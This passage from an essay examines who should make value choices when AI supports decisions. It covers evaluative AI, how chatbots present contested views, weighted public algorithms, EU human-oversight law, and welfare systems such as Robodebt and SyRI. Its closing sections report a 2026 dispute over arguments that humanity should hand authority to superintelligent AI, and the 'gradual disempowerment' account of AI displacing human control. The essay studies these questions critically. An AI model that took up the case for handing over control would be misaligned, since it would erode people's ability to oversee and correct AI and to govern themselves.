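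Tim Miller proposed one alternative, "evaluative AI", in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The program may rule out unlikely options, but the user decides which of the others to examine and asks for the evidence for and against each. A board member interested in timetable D could ask for this evidence without first learning which timetable the program ranks highest. Miller hopes people will then rely on the evidence instead of a recommendation.

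Tests of the idea have had mixed results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) measured each piece of evidence by how much more probable it is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. For example, a symptom three times as common in people with a disease as in people without it counts in favour of the disease. Participants who saw such evidence made more accurate decisions and relied less on the program than those who received a recommendation, though they were slightly more likely to reject good advice. But in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), showing people evidence for and against a hypothesis made them slower and no more accurate. Many looked at the evidence only superficially, so it seems to help only people who actually weigh it.

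Both experiments scored answers as right or wrong, so they provide little evidence about contested choices. The method also suits questions of fact better than questions of value. An item such as "5,000 families disrupted" counts against timetable D only to the extent that someone cares about disruption; it does not change the probability that D is best. Whoever writes the list of pros and cons must also decide which effects to include.

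Showing several options can help people find out what they care about. *Supporting AI-Augmented Meta-Decision Making with InDecision* (Castañeda, Mindel and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that generates eight options for a decision, asks the user to keep three, and then suggests up to six criteria that might explain the choice. The user corrects the criteria and receives eight new options that test them. Some of the 11 people who tried it had thought they had only two options and discovered others in between.

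The pilot had no comparison group, so it does not show whether several options reduce over-reliance or merely add work. As with autocomplete, users may accept a suggested criterion because it sounds plausible, even if it played no part in their choice. A better test would give similar people either one recommendation or several options, then ask everyone a few days later how much each objective matters to them. If the answers differed by format, the format would have changed people's values as well as their choices.

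### How developers want models to answer

People increasingly ask general-purpose chatbots contested questions, and developers have to decide what counts as a good answer. In 2024 the computer scientist Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways for a model to reflect varied values. Suppose 60 per cent of a city's parents prefer timetable B, 30 per cent prefer D and 10 per cent prefer A, and a parent asks which is best. The model can list the reasonable views and explain the case for each timetable. It can adopt a chosen view, so that a parent who says sleep matters most is given the case for D. Or it can match the spread of opinion among parents, answering B six times in ten, D three times and A once.

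Matching the spread is useful for simulating a survey, but a parent who asks only once would get advice picked by chance. Adopting a chosen view respects the user's values but may reinforce a view the user has not thought through. For someone still deciding, the list is usually the most useful of the three.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The 2025 versions asked models to present the strongest case for each significant view and to give more attention to views with better factual support. If a user asked for the "best" view without saying what "best" meant, models were supposed to explain that there is no universal answer. The exception was violations of fundamental human rights, which OpenAI wanted models to call wrong. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and human agency, with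 faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets. This suits a personal choice, such as a patient's, better than a public one, where serving the user's values may mean neglecting everyone else's.

In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on political questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally not volunteer political opinions. One reason it gives is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

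Anthropic and OpenAI have both measured political balance in their models. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of requests that differed only in their political side, such as requests to argue for Democratic and for Republican health policy. A model passed a pair if its two answers were equally helpful. The scores were 97 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for xAI's Grok 4, 95 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, 89 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 per cent less political bias than their predecessors on about 500 questions, and that emotionally charged questions produced the most bias. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

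Such tests detect when a model argues well for one party and badly for the other. They do not show whether its answers include views that neither party holds, and two equally superficial answers would count as balanced. The companies also wrote the tests for their own products, although two competitors scored higher than Anthropic's models on Anthropic's test.

### Deciding which views are reasonable

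A model that lists the reasonable views has to leave some out, and critics rightly object that choosing which ones is also a value judgement. If a developer includes every timetable that at least 5 per cent of parents support, timetable A is on the list, but if the minimum is 15 per cent, it is not. Counting all residents instead of parents might change the list again. A rule based on current support also works against new moral ideas that have few supporters, as votes for women once did. If the choice is left to experts or courts, they have to make the value judgement instead.

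Some lists can still be better than others. A developer can publish its rule for choosing which views to list, apply it equally to views it likes and dislikes, and have the model mention that other positions exist. People who disagree with the rule can then criticise it, as a board member can criticise a published price per family, which they could not do if the model presented one view as undisputed. Including a view is also a smaller commitment than endorsing it, so people who would never agree on the best timetable may still agree that A, B and D should all be included.

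The hardest cases are those where listing a view could do harm. Someone who asks whether a minority should lose its right to vote may take a balanced answer as a sign that the question is open. Most people would probably accept OpenAI's exception for human rights in the case of slavery. But they disagree about whether abortion or assisted dying is a question of fundamental rights, so the exception cannot settle how a model should treat those topics. Users can ask for a missing view only if they know it exists, so developers have good reason to test a model's lists with people who hold minority opinions.

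## Who may settle the value choice

When a developer decides which views a chatbot lists, or an analyst sets a weight, they make a value choice for other people. Their right to do so is a question of legitimacy, meaning whether people who dislike a decision still have good reason to accept it. Political scientists, lawyers and decision analysts give different answers, and in 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies began arguing about it in public.

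### Politics without a ground truth

A lender can train a program on past loans because it knows which borrowers repaid. Training adjusts the program until its predictions fit these known outcomes, which are called the "ground truth". In *Between technochauvinism and human‑centrism*, König and Wenzelburger (2021) argue that politics has no comparable ground truth, since citizens do not all agree on which past decisions about abortion or assisted suicide were right.

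A government might try to train a program on citizens' satisfaction instead. König and Wenzelburger see two further obstacles. Voters often cannot tell which policy caused an improvement, and party loyalty affects their judgement. Political situations also seldom repeat closely enough for a program to learn from them.

They conclude that democratic decisions get their legitimacy mainly from procedures. People who disagree about the best policy can still agree on how to decide, provided the rules protect basic rights and let the losers contest and later reverse the result. A program learns how to reach a goal somebody has set, but a democracy also has to work out what its goals should be and may change them, as many societies have changed their views on gender roles.

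On this view, algorithms may help choose the means but not the goals. König and Wenzelburger give two conditions: the objectives must be fairly clear and stable, and similar situations must recur. Abortion law fails the first condition. Economic policy comes somewhat closer to meeting it, since nearly everyone wants more jobs, but people disagree about what to give up for them. Algorithms are best suited to narrower choices of policy instrument. Some Danish municipalities, for example, use them to predict where elderly people will need help.

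But people also disagree about procedures. König and Wenzelburger acknowledge that Britain's majoritarian democracy and Belgium's consensus democracy differ greatly in what they accept as an expression of the public will. There is no ground truth about which is right. The argument therefore depends on most citizens accepting their country's procedures, and it is weaker where many do not.

Innerarity (2023), in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take‑over of democracy*, argues that AI cannot take over politics without making it worse, however far the technology advances. In his account, politics begins when the experts have given their advice, the data have been collected, and it is still unclear what to do.

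One of his reasons is about ability. He writes that algorithms need clear categories and handle ambiguity badly, and that a machine needs an enormous number of pictures to recognise a cat, while a child can do it after seeing two. This is a weak basis for a permanent limit, because current language models can discuss ambiguous cases in ordinary language. His other reason, which doesn't depend on ability, is that democracies get their ultimate legitimacy from the people's authorisation, though he thinks they also usually decide better than the alternatives. Even a program that perfectly predicted which school timetable families would come to prefer would have no right to impose that timetable. The families' representatives could vote to adopt the program's choice, as long as they could also change their minds.

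### When the means change the goal

The line between means and goals is hard to draw in practice. Suppose a city council wants less crime and lets a program direct police patrols. König and Wenzelburger note that this may reduce crime but harm civil liberties to a degree that is hard to quantify. If the police have stopped one group unfairly in the past, the program may also learn to send more patrols to the neighbourhoods where those stops took place. The council chose the goal of less crime without deciding who should lose some of their liberty to achieve it.

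Job training raises the same problem. Suppose a parliament wants to reduce unemployment and pays for 100 training places. A place raises the chance of finding work by 20 percentage points for people who have just lost a job, and by 12 points for people who have been out of work for years. The 100 places produce 20 extra jobs if they all go to the first group and 12 if they all go to the second. A program that allocates places to maximise jobs will therefore never train the long-term unemployed. The parliament may have wanted to create the most jobs or to help those in greatest need, but it did not have to choose between these aims until someone decided how to allocate the places.

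König and Wenzelburger concede in a footnote that choosing an instrument can be political, but maintain that on average it is better suited to algorithms than choosing goals. That is plausible. Officials could check whether the best few instruments differ mainly in cost and speed, or in who gains and who loses. If they differ mainly in who gains and who loses, officials could send the choice back to the body that set the goal. The parliament would then decide whether training the long-term unemployed is worth eight fewer jobs. But nearly every instrument affects some people more than others, so someone would still have to decide which differences are large enough to justify sending the choice back.

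Politicians can also interfere with the evidence about means. König and Wenzelburger describe a dashboard of information about Milan that could have helped the city improve its services, but politicians interfered with it before the Expo 2015 world's fair to make the city look better.

### The case for delegating more

Defenders of delegation can reply that human judgement is a poor standard to preserve. People who choose between the same two kidney patients on different days often contradict themselves, and when officials change school hours one school at a time, the best-connected schools may gain the most. König and Wenzelburger cite a 2019 survey in which about 30 per cent of people in some European countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, could imagine machines replacing their politicians. They add that people may have answered this way more from dissatisfaction with politicians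 than from trust in machines.

A more careful proposal keeps politicians in charge of the weights and lets a program apply them. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, by Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), describes this arrangement with a formula. A public body chooses the algorithm A with the highest value of

F(A) = g(A) + Σwₘρₘ(A),

where g(A) is the main objective, such as the number of people who find work, each ρₘ(A) is a statistic about society, such as women's employment, and each wₘ is a weight. Anyone who reads that a weight is 0.5 can argue that it should be 0.6. If 500 caseworkers each apply weights of their own without stating them, the public has nothing definite to argue about. The dispute over US lung allocation illustrates the advantage, because patients and doctors could object to a published increase from 10 to 15 per cent.

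A published weight can mislead. The lung score gave blood type a weight of 5 per cent, but this was worth less than half a point to any patient. Lobbyists can also target whoever sets the weights, and fixed rules handle unusual cases badly. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, describes a trade-off between certainty and predictability on one side and fairness in the individual case on the other, and regards the balance as a political decision.

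These replies are stronger objections to secret or unchangeable weights than to delegation itself. The case for delegation is strongest when an agency has many similar cases, an accountable body sets the weights in public and reviews them regularly, and an official can make exceptions and give reasons. The case is weak for decisions that a government makes only once, because consistency across cases then matters little.

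### Convincing the people affected

Even a sound model can fail if the people affected reject it. *What is legitimate decision support?* (Meinard and Tsoukiàs, 2022) distinguishes a model's validity from its legitimacy. A model is valid if it is sound by the analyst's standards and useful to the client. Its legitimacy also depends on the organisation, the wider society and everyone else the decision affects.

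Meinard and Tsoukiàs give an example from New York. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the city's fire department commissioned a large study from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, on where to put fire stations. Casualties were rising sharply because fire crews arrived late. Meinard and Tsoukiàs call the study a technical success, but it caused political controversy and conflict with the trade unions, and these drastically reduced the effect of its proposals.

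People can reasonably resist a valid study. In an invented city with ten equally large neighbourhoods, moving one fire station cuts arrival times by two minutes in two neighbourhoods and adds two minutes in the neighbourhood that loses the station. The model correctly predicts that the city's average will fall by 12 seconds, but residents of the third neighbourhood can fairly ask why the average should decide.

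Opposition does not prove that a proposal is illegitimate, because the opponents may be protecting an unfair advantage. Theories of legitimacy also conflict. If a majority votes to deny a minority education and health insurance, a theory based only on procedure may call the decision legitimate, while a theory based on outcomes will not. Meinard and Tsoukiàs treat such theories as sources of arguments and propose that decision support is legitimate if someone gives a justification for it that meets two conditions:

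- Effectiveness: it convinces the people it addresses.
- Truthfulness: whoever develops it actively seeks as many and as diverse counterarguments as possible, including from outsiders and people whom the process has pushed aside.

The second condition is needed because a skilled manipulator could meet the first. Misleading arguments usually stress convenient facts and leave out inconvenient ones, which opponents are likely to bring up.

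Meinard and Tsoukiàs apply this to COMPAS, the American tool that predicts reoffending. They think arguments over whether it is unfair are inconclusive, because definitions of fairness conflict. They object instead that its designers imposed one view of fairness without discussing or explaining it. In Boston, a search for counterarguments would probably have uncovered the objections of parents with young children before the district published its timetable.

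Meinard and Tsoukiàs go too far in suggesting that a justification that survives a thorough enough search will convince everyone. Some Boston parents would probably have rejected the early starts whatever reasons the district gave. Meinard and Tsoukiàs do accept that every justification is provisional and that the realistic aim is to find the best one available at the time. Their first condition would be more achievable if it required the losing side to agree only that the decision-makers had heard and answered its objections. Legitimacy would then depend partly on fair procedure, as König and Wenzelburger recommend.

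The conditions are also hard to meet in practice. Analysts usually talk to representatives, and convincing a union official may not convince the firefighters. Analysts reuse software and data from earlier projects, whose assumptions nobody on the current project has examined. A justification that answers every objection may be too long for most people to read.

### Which human should choose

Requiring a human to make the final decision leaves open which human should make it. Tschiatschek and colleagues distinguish a strategic decision-maker, such as a ministry that introduces a system, from the practical decision-makers who use it in individual cases. In their main example, an employment service's algorithm predicts each jobseeker's chances and recommends help, such as a training course, but a caseworker makes the final choice.

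If caseworkers can override every recommendation, the ministry does not control which values the system serves. Limiting overrides only partly solves this. Suppose algorithm A would score 10 on the ministry's measure if caseworkers always followed it, but could score as low as 6 under the most harmful overrides the limit allows. Algorithm B would score 9 if always followed, and no lower than 8 under the same limit. A ministry that expects full compliance will pick A, and one that wants to guard against the worst case will pick B.

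To test how much overrides matter, the researchers used a standard dataset on 506 areas around Boston. Their program classified each area's homes as above or below the median price. They penalised it for linking its answers to the proportion of Black residents (with a weight of 0.5) or to the property tax rate (0.25). These weights stood for the strategic decision-maker's values. A wide range of other weights would have changed at most 1 per cent of the decisions, or about five areas. A caseworker who may override one decision in a hundred could therefore replace the official weights with many others. The finding could also mean that the exact weights made little difference here.

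In another test, the researchers corrected some of the program's decisions to match the true prices. The corrections made the results worse on the ministry's social measures, and the researchers attribute this to bias in the data. So officials who get more individual cases right can move the overall result away from the ministry's aims.

A final test divided the areas into two groups by their proportion of Black residents, as if different officials were responsible for each group. Lower figures are better in the two middle columns of the table.

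| Strategy | Link to race | Link to tax rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the aims to all areas together | 6.65 | 3.40 | 45% |
| Correct some decisions locally | 7.99 | 3.56 | 55% |
| Pursue the same aims in each group separately | 5.94 | 3.88 | 48% |

Tschiatschek and colleagues conclude that well-meaning officials need to coordinate, for instance by seeing up-to-date figures for decisions across the country. Their reasoning is sound, since a national fairness target can be missed even if every office does what looks best locally, but the study's results support the conclusion only weakly. In the two middle columns, each local strategy differs from the first row by less than twice the standard error of the difference, assuming independent errors, and guessing would be right about half the time. The study also didn't involve real officials.

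Officials are not always wrong to depart from the system's aims. A caseworker may know that a jobseeker has just become a carer, information the program lacks. Virginia's judges partly undid the purpose of the state's risk scores by being lenient towards young offenders, but they were following a long-standing principle of their courts. Whether such a departure is a fault depends on whether the law gave the choice to that official.

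### Discretion as a duty

McCann examines this question in Canadian public law, where discretion is both a power and a duty. Officials with discretion must stay within their authority, avoid arbitrary decisions and bias, keep an open mind, and actually exercise their judgement. An official who applies a guideline mechanically "fetters" their discretion, and a court can find the decision unreasonable. The person affected has a right to have someone decide in this way, but no right to a particular result.

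Vancouver issues a dog licence to any owner who supplies the required information and pays. This requires no judgement, and McCann sees no problem in letting an algorithm do it. Deciding whether a dog has a known tendency to attack without provocation does require judgement. McCann argues that an algorithm cannot exercise discretion, even if its decisions match those of human officials. A program that follows fixed instructions fetters discretion, and one that varies its answers at random is arbitrary.

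An algorithm can still be a tool. McCann imagines an animal shelter where a program recommends whether to approve, reject or further examine each application to adopt a dog. An employee reads the recommendation, checks the form for any reason to depart from it, finds none and follows the recommendation. In McCann's view, the employee has exercised discretion.

But the employee must be free to refuse the tool. Canadian courts have held that a tribunal cannot impose consultation meetings on members who are deciding a case. McCann argues by analogy that an agency should not require its employees to use a tool for discretionary decisions unless the legislature tells it to. Heavy workloads can also remove that freedom. An employee who must make 200 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and may have no realistic choice but to follow the tool.

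This argument is persuasive when a legislature has deliberately left room for judgement because it could not foresee every case. Applicants who mainly want a quick and correct answer may care less about who gave it. McCann accepts that a legislature can put certainty first, within constitutional limits.

### Human oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output.

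Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, explains that the law already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Jordan Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation postponed the main deadline for eight categories of high-risk system by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The categories include systems that public authorities use to decide who can receive benefits. The amendment left the duties on human oversight unchanged. Raposo, who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, thinks in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only bought itself time.

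The power to reverse a single output lets an official correct a mistake the program has made about one person, but it gives the official no say over the system's threshold, weights or purpose.

### Robodebt, SyRI and shifting the blame

Two welfare systems show what individual review can miss. Australia's Robodebt scheme, as Hatipoğlu describes it, compared income records and used averages to claim money back from people on benefits. Suppose someone earns $13,000 in six months of work and then receives benefits for six months with no other income. Averaging spreads the earnings over the year at $500 a fortnight, so the person seems to have had undeclared income while on benefits. An official who looked at the payslips could correct this factual error. But it was a value choice to make recipients, including people who could not easily use an online system, prove that they owed nothing.

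The Dutch system SyRI combined data from several public bodies to identify people who seemed more likely to commit benefit or tax fraud. A court stopped its use in 2020 on human rights grounds. An official who checks flagged people one at a time can clear those who have done nothing wrong, but cannot decide whether the state should search people's data this way. The court could decide that, but only after the government had started using the system.

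When a tool separates the people who set the rules from those who apply them, each group can blame the other or the tool. McCann warns that designers and buyers do not see the effects on the public, while front-line staff may leave responsibility to the algorithm. McCann bases this warning on legal and theoretical argument and does not measure how often staff do this. Tschiatschek and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Bader and Kaiser, which reported that people can become detached when they feel removed from the basis of a decision.

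In Kentucky, a recommendation that let judges share the blame for mistakes may have made them more lenient, so shifting blame need not lead to harsher decisions. But anyone harmed by a decision still needs a person who will answer for it. An agency could name the official who approved the weights or threshold and the official who decided the case, and require both to give reasons. People could then challenge the rule as well as its application, though this would not stop staff from deferring to the tool.

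### The AI companies' dispute of November 2026

The same questions arise on a larger scale if AI systems become much more capable than people. Madison Mills reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November 2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. People who hold this view argue that if the figures show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. By the same reasoning, they say, if AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wants people to have agency over the future.

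The argument from cars is strong where everyone accepts the measure of success, such as deaths per mile. It does not extend to allocating kidneys among patients, because people disagree about what makes one allocation better than another.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Even if a central authority decided faster, he argued, that would not justify giving up self-determination.

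Amodei separated governing society from completing a task. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but described his view of automating tasks as "mixed", giving the examples of driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. Madison Mills reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) that he thinks such automation is clearly desirable in many cases and will save many lives. He also thinks it may make sense to slow or stop some uses to limit job losses, and to restrict how far AI can build more powerful AI by itself.

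Axios stood by its report, which relied on unnamed sources and on Amodei's earlier remarks. In February he told The New York Times that people would want to turn safety-critical decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay he suggested, as one possible future, that AI systems could distribute an economy's resources according to what they think makes sense to reward, perhaps on principles derived from human values. He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his earlier remarks. The February remark fits his distinction if a safety-critical decision is a task. The essay is harder to reconcile with it, since distributing a society's resources is a large part of governing.

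His distinction resembles the one between goals and means and has the same weakness. Driving a car is a task, but someone must decide how much delay to accept to make pedestrians safer. A company that makes this choice for millions of cars in effect sets a rule for public streets.

The executives disagree less than their statements suggest. Castro reports that Altman also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans.

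In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a widespread belief in the industry that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies. He said people share this belief because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good. He urged his audience to reject the belief, and later published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), which gives his own views and not necessarily OpenAI's.

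*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), explains how such a change could happen without anyone choosing it. Firms and governments that replace people with cheaper or better AI systems would outcompete those that do not. Voting and consumer choice would then have less influence, and states that no longer depended on people's work would have less reason to serve them. The argument is theoretical, and governments could respond before the process went far. But it shows a gap in any rule that allows AI to complete tasks but forbids it to govern. A parliament could approve each task for good reasons and still lose control of government, unless it also periodically reviewed the total it had delegated.
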